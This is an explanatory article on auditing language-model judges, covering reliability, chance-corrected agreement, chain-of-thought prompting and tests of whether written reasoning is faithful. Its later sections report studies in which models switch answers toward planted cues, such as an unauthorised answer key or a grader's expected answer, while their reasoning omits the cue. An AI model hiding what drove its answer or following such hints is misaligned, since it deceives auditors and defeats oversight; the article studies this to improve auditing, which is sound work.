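# Auditing language model judgements with chain-of-thought prompts, self-consistency checks and peer review by other models

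## Judgements, audits, reliability and validity

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, and people now often ask such programs for decisions about other texts. A company may ask a second model whether each of its customer-service chatbot's replies was accurate, and a software team may ask one how serious a reported bug is. Such a decision is called a verdict, and a model that gives verdicts on answers, usually those of other models, is called a judge. A judge works through thousands of items in the time a person needs for a handful, so people check only a small share of its verdicts. An audit is a procedure for finding out how far to trust the verdicts.

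### The forms a verdict takes

The simplest verdict is a correctness label. The judge reads a question and an answer and writes "correct" or "incorrect", or "pass" or "fail". A score rates the answer on a scale, such as 1 to 10, often using a rubric that states what an answer must contain to earn each level. For a pairwise preference, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In any of these formats, the prompt may also include a reference solution for comparison.

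Each format has drawbacks. Comparing every pair among 10 models takes 45 match-ups for each question, and among 100 models it takes 4,950. Scoring avoids that growth, but two answers of slightly different quality may both receive an 8, and an 8 from one judge may not mean the same as an 8 from the model that replaces it. One format can also be converted into another. Comparing two scores gives a preference, and a cut-off turns a score into a pass or a fail. Whoever sets the cut-off then also determines how lenient the judge appears.

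### Why models judge, and why their verdicts need auditing

Code can grade a multiple-choice exam by comparing each answer with a key, but essays, summaries and advice have no key. Older automatic measures counted the words that an answer shared with a reference text, which works badly when two good answers can have few words in common. Human graders judge such answers better, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using strong models instead of human graders, and it gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge".

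Automated grading spread quickly. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators, describes it as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI systems. The guide was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union. Methods for checking the graders have lagged behind. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and reproducible as "only beginning to emerge".

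Judges need auditing because they are language models too, and can be as confidently wrong as the models they grade. A judge may accept a wrong solution because it reads well, or favour whichever answer comes first in the prompt (position bias). It may also respond to a cue, meaning information that should not affect the verdict, such as a label naming the answer's author. These biases matter more at scale because random errors largely cancel out over ten thousand verdicts, while a consistent preference for one style of answer pushes them all in the same direction. A developer who picks models by those verdicts will end up with models that write in that style.

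The most direct remedy is to compare the verdicts with those of people, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends doing so on a representative sample. That takes expert time, which was the scarce resource to begin with. Auditors therefore also rely on three checks that require only further calls to a model:

- A chain-of-thought prompt makes the judge write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, in the hope that the verdict improves and that a reader can see where it went wrong.
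- A self-consistency check puts the same question to the judge several times and measures how often the most common verdict comes back.
- Peer review has other models examine the answer or the verdict, either separately or in discussion.

### Why the same question can get two verdicts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a number z for every token it might write next, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws one token at random. This drawing is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens:

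p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If a judge would write "correct" with probability 70% and "incorrect" with probability 30% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes about 84 to 16 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 60 to 40 at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so "temperature 0" means that the software always picks that token. When a judge reasons before deciding, chance also affects the reasoning, because the software samples hundreds of tokens before the verdict. A different word in the second sentence can lead to a different conclusion.

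Commercial services return varying outputs even when a judge runs at temperature 0, a setting that should make it repeat itself exactly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

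Many recent models do not let the auditor set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that a request specifying a temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Microsoft lists temperature among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support. An auditor can still ask such a model the same question twenty times, but the developer has fixed how much the replies will vary.

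### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

An auditor who wants reasoning from an older model has to ask for it. The prompt might tell the judge to solve the problem itself before grading the answer. The chain of thought then appears in the output as ordinary text. The auditor can also run the same judge without this instruction, so that it grades immediately, and compare the results to see what the reasoning contributed.

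Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Users can typically control only how much a model reasons, through a setting called reasoning effort. According to Anthropic, users cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5, so an auditor can no longer compare its verdicts with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 omits the text of its reasoning unless the user requests a summary. Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with only the final output returned by default and summaries optional. An auditor who reads a current model's "reasoning" may therefore be reading a summary of it.

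### What can serve as an outside standard

An auditor needs an outside standard to say that a verdict is wrong. This standard is a source of correct verdicts that does not depend on the models under audit, and in practice it takes one of three forms.

A checkable answer is the firmest standard for testing a model's judgements. An arithmetic problem has a known result, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, although some faulty programs will pass an incomplete set of tests. Expert labels cover more ground, including medical advice and legal drafting, but experts disagree with one another. Some labels record whether an answer is true and others record which of two answers a reader preferred, and a judge can do well against one kind and badly against the other. The third standard is a later outcome, such as whether a forecast comes true or a suspected security flaw turns out to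 be exploitable. Outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, but they arrive late or, for many questions, not at all.

The labels used to check a language model judge should be independent of its verdicts. Labels from another language model do not meet this requirement, since the two models may share mistakes. Expert labels also fail if the experts saw the judge's verdict before giving their own. The sample matters too, because checkable answers are concentrated in mathematics and programming, and accurate grading of algebra does not show that a judge can grade essays.

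### A perfectly repeatable judge that is often wrong

In a hypothetical audit, a judge always prefers the longer of two answers. The auditor gives it 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct answer is longer in 60 of them. The judge therefore picks the right answer 60 times. It gives the same 100 verdicts when asked again the next day, and none of them change when the auditor swaps the order of the answers and rewords the instructions.

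This judge has perfect reliability, which is the stability of verdicts across repetitions, wordings or judges. It has little validity, which is the degree to which verdicts measure what they are meant to measure. Validity always depends on the purpose, so the same judge would be highly valid for an auditor who wanted to know which answers were longer.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, use a simpler case, a judge that always picks the answer in position A. This judge also gives the same verdict every time the test is repeated, but swapping the two answers reveals the bias because the judge then picks the other answer. The judge that prefers longer answers passes the swap test, because swapping doesn't change which answer is longer. A stability test detects a bias only when the change it makes alters the biased judge's verdict.

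Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such judges to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They therefore set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the substance of an answer alone, and it must change when an edit alters the substance enough to change the correct verdict. An auditor could take a correct answer from one of the 100 pairs, replace a true date with a false one of the same length, and check whether the verdict changes. The judge that prefers longer answers would give the same verdict, because the answer's length is unchanged.

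An auditor can usually learn more from low reliability than from high reliability. Suppose a judge labels the same answer "correct" in seven of ten repetitions and "incorrect" in the other three. Its self-consistency on that item, written C, is 0.7. The answer cannot be both, so the auditor knows without any outside standard that at least three of the ten verdicts are wrong. If all ten verdicts were identical, the auditor could not draw a similar conclusion, since they might all be right or all be wrong.

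### Counting errors and correcting agreement for chance

Suppose a judge passes 900 of 1,000 answers, and the auditor wants to know how many of the 1,000 are correct. The 900 passes may include wrong answers, and the 100 failures may include correct ones. The number of correct answers is 900 only if the judge wrongly passed as many answers as it wrongly failed.

Two rates describe these mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between them. If 900 of the 1,000 answers are correct, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time, with a true positive rate of 100%, but its true negative rate is zero because it catches no wrong answers. A judge that passes 90% of answers at random will pass about 900 whether 950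 or 50 are correct. To estimate the number of correct answers from the 900 passes, the auditor needs estimates of both rates, which require some answers whose correctness is already known.

The same two rates describe a check on the judge: the share of correct verdicts that the check leaves alone and the share of incorrect verdicts that it flags.

When the auditor has no known answers, a second judge is the natural thing to try. Let it read the same 1,000 answers, also pass 900, and agree with the first judge on 850 of them. An agreement of 85% sounds high. The full count is less impressive:

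| | Second judge passes | Second judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge passes | 825 | 75 | 900 |
| First judge fails | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Two judges that each passed 90% of answers at random, with no regard to content, would both pass an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They would agree on 82% of answers by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, allows for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

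kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Here, agreement could have exceeded chance by 18 percentage points, but it did so by only 3. The table shows that the second judge failed only 25 of the 100 answers that the first judge failed, so the two disagree strongly about which answers are bad.

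Kappa depends on how often each verdict occurs as well as on how well the raters agree. If both judges had passed half the answers and still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70. A kappa from a set of mostly good answers is hard to compare with one from an evenly mixed set, so it makes sense to report the raw agreement and the pass rates beside it.

What kappa measures also depends on who the two raters are. Kappa between a judge and an outside standard is evidence about validity, but between two judges it measures only reliability. Two judges that both always preferred the longer answer would have a kappa of 1. In the table, the judges disagree on 150 answers, and exactly one of them is wrong each time, so together they made at least 150 mistakes. Their shared verdicts on the other 850 answers could all be right, or many could be wrong.

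## Making a model reason before it gives a verdict

A language model computes each new token from all the text that precedes it, including the text it has just written. A judge that must begin with "correct" or "incorrect" can base that verdict only on the prompt. If it writes out a calculation first, the result can also influence the verdict. Prompts for judges differ mainly in what text comes before the verdict and where that text comes from.

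### Free reasoning

The simplest design asks for reasoning and leaves its form open:

> Question: How many minutes are there in a week?
> Answer: 10,800.
> Work through whether this answer is right. Then write CORRECT or INCORRECT on the last line.

A useful reply shows that 7 × 24 × 60 = 10,080 and ends with INCORRECT. An auditor can check the multiplication in a few seconds. A reply that praises the answer's clarity and then accepts it is also informative, because it shows no calculation.

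The drawback is that the judge has no set topics to cover. It may discuss accuracy in one reply and tone in the next, which makes it hard to compare the reasoning behind a thousand verdicts.

### Named criteria and G-Eval

Naming the criteria in advance narrows what the judge considers. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed a well-known method of this kind for scoring summaries and chatbot replies. It starts with a prompt along these lines:

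> You will rate summaries of news articles for coherence, from 1 to 5. A coherent summary reads as one connected account. List the steps a grader should follow.

The model generates a short list of steps: read the article, find its main points, check whether the summary presents them in a sensible order, and choose a score. Software then combines the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary in a second prompt, with instructions to return only a score.

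Liu and colleagues call the list of steps a chain of thought, but the model writes it before seeing any summary. An auditor can read the steps and object to one of them, but gets only a number for each summary.

The last stage separates summaries that would otherwise tie on the same whole number. G-Eval weights each possible score s by the probability p(s) that the model assigns to it:

score = Σ p(s) × s

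Suppose the judge gives one summary a 10% chance of a 2, a 60% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4. The weighted score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. For another summary the chances are 30%, 60% and 10%, and the weighted score is 2.8. The most likely score is 3 in both cases, so ordinary scoring at temperature 0 would hide the difference. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 scores for each summary.

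The G-Eval paper compared the model's scores with human ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. G-Eval with GPT-4 averaged 0.514 on a standard set of summaries, compared with 0.500 without the model-written evaluation steps and 0.474 for the best earlier method. The steps therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement over that method.

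Giving the model named criteria did not remove bias either. On average, GPT-4 scored summaries by its predecessor GPT-3.5 above summaries by freelance writers, even where human judges had preferred the writers' work. Researchers still use the method. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) used a model to score chatbot replies this way for informativeness, coherence and "humanness".

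### A rubric written once and reused

G-Eval's criteria apply to any summary. A rubric can be much more specific if its author writes it for a single question:

> Question: Why does the Moon have phases?
> Give 1 point for stating that the Sun always lights half of the Moon.
> Give 1 point for stating that we see a changing share of the lit half as the Moon orbits the Earth.
> Give 0 in total if the answer states that the Earth's shadow causes the phases.
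> For each point, quote the words that earn it. Then write the total.

Software attaches the same rubric to every answer to this question. An astronomer can approve the rubric before grading starts, and an auditor can later count how often the judge awarded each point. A fixed rubric also prevents contradictory verdicts caused by a standard that shifts between answers. The quotations are easy to check because they either appear in the answer or do not. Asking the judge for them before the score is a simple form of evidence-first prompting.

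The weakness is that a mistake in the rubric affects every score. If the astronomer forgets a valid explanation, the judge will consistently mark down everyone who gives it.

### Solving the problem first, or reading a solution

A judge can also produce its own solution and compare the answer with it:

> First work out for yourself how many minutes there are in a week. Then grade the answer below against your result.

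Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning before a verdict on GPT-4 in 2023. They took ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two weaker models, and showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 judgements. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6.

In the remaining failures, GPT-4 often made the same mistake as the answer it was grading. In one case, it misjudged an elementary problem that it could solve when it saw the question alone. Although the prompt asks the judge to write its own solution first, the candidate answers are already in the prompt, so every token of that solution depends on them.

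Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing any candidate answer, and gave it that solution as a reference in a second prompt. Failures fell to 3 in 20. The drop from 14 is large, but with only ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance.

Published judge prompts do not always have the model write its own answer before it sees the candidates. In the prompt from *PopAlign* (2024), GPT-4 must write its own answer, compare both candidates with it and correct any mistakes before choosing one of five verdicts. Both candidates are in the prompt from the start, so their errors can still affect the judge's own answer.

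A reference solution gives the auditor one short text to check for each question, however many answers the judge will grade against it. If the judge wrote the reference, it isn't an independent standard, because a judge that misinterprets the question will write a wrong reference and then fail the answers that disagree with it. Having an expert write the solution avoids this problem but takes the expert's time.

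### Reasons written after the verdict

With some prompts, the model gives its verdict first. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), GPT-4 reads two answers, writes two scores on the first line, and explains them underneath. This is convenient because a program can read the first line and ignore the rest.

The software sampled the scores before the explanation existed, so the explanation cannot have influenced them. The model then computed its explanation from text that included the scores, so the scores influenced the explanation. If chance had produced "8 6" instead of "6 8", the model would probably have explained why the first answer was better.

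Putting the reasoning first allows it to affect the verdict but does not guarantee that it will. A judge might favour the longer answer from the start and still write about accuracy. Separate tests are needed to check whether the written reasoning shows what decided the verdict.

A model trained to reason before it answers may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gives a verdict, even when the verdict is on the first visible line. The model still writes the visible explanation below the verdict afterwards.

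### How much accuracy reasoning adds

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the main designs on the same items, using three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Users can switch these models' trained reasoning, or "thinking", on and off, so the same model can judge with and without it.

The items came from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs labelled to show which answer is better. Its categories are ordinary chat, hard chat (pairs that differ in subtle ways), safety (whether the answer rightly refuses or complies) and reasoning (mathematics and code). The judges saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the results for the largest of the three models, which has 4 billion parameters. The last two columns show the average accuracy and the computation per verdict, relative to the plain prompt.

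| Prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8× |

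Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points for less than twice the computation. Showing the judge seven example pairs with their correct verdicts, known as few-shot prompting, added 4.5 points but took over eight times as much computation, because the model must process all seven examples again for every item. The reference answers, which came from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave more than half of thinking's benefit with less computation.

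The gains varied widely between categories. Thinking added 19 points on both hard chat and reasoning, but only one point on ordinary chat, where there was little room to improve. On safety, the rubric, the reference and the worked examples all did better than thinking. A judge that doesn't know the safety policy cannot work it out by thinking for longer. Jayarao and colleagues attribute the rubric's success to the nature of the task, because a safety verdict applies a policy and the rubric spelled out what counted as a proper refusal.

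Their rubrics each covered a whole subset of the benchmark, so the results do not show how well a rubric for a single question would work. A rubric also needs a judge capable of applying it. With the smallest model, at 0.6 billion parameters, the safety rubric lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%. With thinking, that model scored 48.1% on safety and 46.6% on hard chat, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

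Thinking made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent as well. When the two answers were swapped, it gave the same verdict 91% of the time with thinking and 83% without. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, consistency was 83% with thinking and 74% without. The accuracy gain also held outside English, with average accuracy across 23 languages rising from 75.6% to 84.5%.

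### Where reasoning adds little or does harm

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, using RewardBench and two other benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little, and accuracy sometimes fell.

The non-reasoning judge also had to give a short explanation before its verdict, so the comparison is between long, trained reasoning and a few sentences of prompted reasoning. The gains might have been larger against a judge that wrote only a verdict.

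Three cases show how the effect of reasoning depends on the item. In one, the task was to find how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is eight, because the range contains seven multiples of 7 and 49 counts twice (7 × 7). The non-reasoning judge preferred the more detailed solution, even though that solution miscounted the factors of 7 in 49. The reasoning judge worked through the calculation and chose the other solution.

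In a chat example, one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. Both judges chose iron oxide, so the extra reasoning did not improve the verdict.

On the third item, a medical multiple-choice question, the non-reasoning judge chose correctly and the reasoning judge did not. The reasoning judge treated the question as mainly about testing a patient's sense of vibration, argued for the option that fitted this reading, and rejected the better answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of failure as reasoning that widens the evaluation and brings in irrelevant considerations.

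Overall, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 82.2% to 87.9% and used about 6.4 times as many tokens. Jayarao and colleagues' figure of under twice the compute measures something different, because it includes the work of reading the prompt, which is the same whether or not the judge thinks. If only the work of writing the output is counted, their 4-billion-parameter judge used about 3.6 to 7.3 times as much compute when it thought, depending on the category. To estimate a bill, an auditor needs to know what the provider charges for prompt tokens and for output tokens.

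Reasoning helps on some items and not others, so using it only where it helps would save computation. Leaving the choice to the judge does not work, because when Zhang and colleagues did this with the Qwen3 models, the models reasoned more than 99% of the time. The team instead trained a small neural network to predict when reasoning is needed from the text of the question and answers.

They also tried this network on two 8-billion-parameter models based on Meta's Llama, one of which reasons at length. Always using the non-reasoning model gave 67.3% accuracy, and always using the reasoning model gave 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost. Choosing between them for each item gave 80.9% at 2.9 times the cost. Choosing can be more accurate than always reasoning because it avoids some of the items where reasoning makes the verdict worse.

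All the models in both comparisons are small and much weaker than current frontier models, so the exact percentages will not carry over. Zhang and colleagues found that larger judges had less to gain from reasoning because they made fewer mistakes without it. The contrast between checking a calculation and recalling a fact is more likely to hold, because reasoning can produce an intermediate result but cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

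### Reasoning that the judge reads

In the methods described so far, the judge writes its own reasoning. Many answers now come from models that also reason, and an auditor could show the judge that reasoning, hoping to expose mistakes. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests how this affects the judge's verdicts.

Tu and colleagues had one model answer questions and gave its answers to a range of judges, with and without the answering model's chain of thought. Each judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, with no reasoning of its own. The researchers counted "certain" as a pass and compared the verdicts with known answers.

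In one setting, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged 500 answers that the 32-billion-parameter version gave to factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Only 35.6% of the answers were correct.

| | Answer alone | Answer with its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the answer | 63.8% | 93.6% |
| Verdict matches the correct label | 54.6% | 41.2% |
| Wrong answer passed (share of all answers) | 36.8% | 58.4% |
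| Correct answer rejected (share of all answers) | 8.6% | 0.4% |

When the judge reasoned first, its true negative rate fell from about 43% to 9%, and it rejected almost nothing. Reasoning helped it recognise correct answers, but 64.4% of the answers were wrong, so this gain did not make up for the extra wrong answers it accepted.

Chains of thought can mislead because they stay coherent after an early error. When asked about the music video for Green Day's song "21 Guns", one model placed the song on the wrong album and then made up a plausible story about a woman who was not in the video. A judge that does not know the right name has little basis for rejecting that story.

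More capable judges sometimes benefited from seeing the reasoning. When the answers and reasoning came from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, showing the reasoning raised the share of correct verdicts from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63.4% to 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1, while GPT-4o stayed at 74.0%. All three judges date from 2024 or 2025.

This advantage disappeared when the reasoning came from a stronger model. With answers and chains of thought from DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 90.0% to 55.8% and GPT-4o from 88.0% to 51.6%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looked highly plausible even when its answer was wrong. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a judge that isn't misled by a weaker model's reasoning won't be misled by a stronger model's.

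On school mathematics, showing the reasoning to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge raised its agreement with the correct labels from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94% of the answers were correct, so a judge that passed all of them would have scored about the same, and this judge passed 99% once it saw the reasoning. On a set of harder problems with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, showing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

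Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the beginning of the chains of thought. GPT-4o's pass rate dropped from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the questions and answers were unchanged. Putting the same statements at the end reduced it only to 39.2%. The irrelevant text influenced the judges, which responded partly to how smoothly the reasoning read.

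The judges in this experiment had to reply without first working through the question, so the results don't show that reasoning for itself harms a judge. The judges might have caught more errors if they had reasoned first. The copying that Zheng and colleagues observed is an intermediate case, because GPT-4 wrote its own solution but could see someone else's mistake. In both experiments, the judge did worse when it read a persuasive wrong answer before forming its own view.

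### When to ask for reasoning

Reasoning is most worth the extra computation when the judge can find an error by working through steps, as in a calculation or a piece of code. In such cases, the judge should solve the problem in a separate call that does not contain the answer under review. If a trusted solution already exists, the auditor should give it to the judge.

For a question of fact, a reference answer or source document is likely to help more than a longer chain of thought. If the verdict applies a policy, the auditor should write the policy as a rubric. The auditor should also leave the answering model's reasoning out of the prompt unless they want a verdict on that reasoning.

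A small trial will show whether these rules hold for a particular judge. The auditor runs the judge with and without reasoning on items with known answers, then counts how many verdicts reasoning corrected and how many it made wrong. If the model always reasons, the auditor has to compare low and high reasoning effort instead.

In the reasoning category, thinking corrected 16.6% of the verdicts from Jayarao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge and made 1.7% wrong that had been right. In ordinary chat, it corrected 2.7% and spoiled 1.8%, which gave about eight more correct verdicts per thousand for roughly one and a half times the computation.

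The auditor should decide whether the judge model will reason before its verdict, and only then run the other checks, because reasoning can change how much the model's repeated verdicts vary and which mistakes it shares with other judges.

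## Whether the written reasoning shows what decided the verdict

A judge may favour an answer because the prompt calls it the work of an expert, but then write that it chose the answer for being clearer and more complete. A judge that did choose the answer for those reasons could write the same explanation, so an auditor cannot tell the two cases apart by reading it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the verdict. It is separate from accuracy, since reasoning can improve a judge's verdicts and still leave out something that influenced them. Researchers measure faithfulness by changing either the prompt or the reasoning and observing the effect on the verdict.

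### Adding a cue to the prompt

In a cue test, the experimenter asks a question twice, once as it stands and once with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C." If the model's answer moves from B to C, the cue probably caused the change. The experimenter then checks whether the reasoning mentions the professor. The usual measure is

faithfulness rate = (answers that moved to the cue and acknowledge it) / (all answers that moved to the cue)

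If 40 of 100 answers change when the cue is added, and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The rate leaves out the 60 unchanged answers. A few of the 40 may have changed by chance, and these lower the rate even though the cue did not influence them.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for chains of thought in 2023. Cues such as a suggested answer changed models' answers on hard reasoning tasks, and the explanations did not mention the cues. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of cue on models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Explanations that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

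### Editing the reasoning

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested the Claude models of the time by editing their written reasoning instead of the question and checking whether the answer changed.

Imagine a judge that writes "7 × 24 = 168, and 168 × 60 = 10,080" and then rejects the answer 10,800. An experimenter could make three kinds of edit:

- Truncation cuts the reasoning off after 168. If the judge still rejects the answer, it did not need the written multiplication by 60.
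- An inserted mistake changes 168 to 180, which makes the product 10,800. A judge that relies on the written calculation should now accept the answer.
- A paraphrase keeps the content and changes the words. The verdict should stay the same, and if it does not, something about the wording was affecting it.

If the verdict stays the same after an auditor inserts a mistake into the reasoning, the judge may never have used the calculation, or it may have corrected the mistake. Lanham and colleagues found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied widely from task to task.

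To edit the reasoning, an auditor needs its full text and a way to make the model continue from an altered version. An auditor who receives only a summary cannot run this test, but can still add a cue to the prompt and check whether the verdicts change.

The two methods can also disagree about the same verdict. A label might lead a judge to look for faults in one answer, and the faults it lists might then decide the verdict. If the reasoning never mentions the label, it fails the cue test, but it passes the editing test because deleting the list would change the verdict.

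### Open-weight reasoning models in 2026

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the cue test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues pointing to the same wrong answer. Five of the cues were written statements. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 of the runs with those five cues, or about a third.

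Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning in each of these cases presented the cue as a reason for the answer. The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that the Anthropic researchers had reported a year earlier. Young suggests that the gap comes from more explicit cues, a possible update to the model and a different way of classifying the reasoning. The two figures are therefore not evidence that the model became more faithful.

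### The measured rate depends on the classifier

The measured faithfulness rate depends on the method used to judge whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges a cue. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a vote by three language models wherever the search found nothing raised it to 82.6%. The third classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the 69.7% reported above.

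| Cue pointing to a wrong answer | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search plus vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

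The gap between the two classifiers was largest for the professor cue. They agreed on 56.5% of those cases, but they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.06. The phrase search and vote counted the reasoning as faithful in 883 cases where Claude did not, and the reverse happened in two cases.

In a typical disputed case, the model's reasoning mentions that the professor suggested B, then works through the problem and also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the professor. Claude counts it as unfaithful, taking the analysis to mean that the professor's opinion was not a reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. Either way, the mention is useful to an auditor because it identifies something in the prompt that may have affected the answer. The claim of an independent analysis deserves some suspicion,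 since the model had chosen a different answer before it saw the professor's.

The choice of classifier also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the phrase search and vote but seventh under Claude. No people labelled the cases, so there are no human labels to show which classifier was more accurate. Claude and the three voting models were themselves acting as judges, so their verdicts need auditing too.

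### Reasoning text and the visible answer

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) took 10,506 cases where the model's answer matched the cue and searched both the reasoning and the visible answer for words related to the cue.

Cue words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the visible answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with cue words in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its visible answers.

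The search's keywords included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to the cue. The search would also miss paraphrases. But the gap between the two texts is large enough to matter when a judge returns only a verdict and a short explanation, because an auditor who reads that explanation may miss an influence that appears in the full reasoning.

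### When reasoning omits a cue but still matters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. Many influences act on a model's answer at once, and a few sentences cannot list them all, so an explanation that leaves one out may be incomplete without being false.

Researchers first ran the cue test on three small models from Meta and Google, and at least 80% of the relevant explanations counted as unfaithful. They then replaced the whole text of those explanations with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had affected it even though it did not mention the cue. In the other cases, a majority in most settings, the model gave the same answer without its reasoning.

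Zaman and Srivastava also separated two routes by which a cue can affect an answer. With p as the probability that the model gives to the suggested answer,

direct effect = p(cue, original reasoning) − p(no cue, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no cue, reasoning written with the cue) − p(no cue, original reasoning)

Suppose a model gives the suggested answer a probability of 10% when the prompt contains no cue and the reasoning was written without one. Adding the cue but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving the cue out but inserting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 10% to 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the professor's opinion had changed the models' reasoning, and the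 changed reasoning made the suggested answer more likely.

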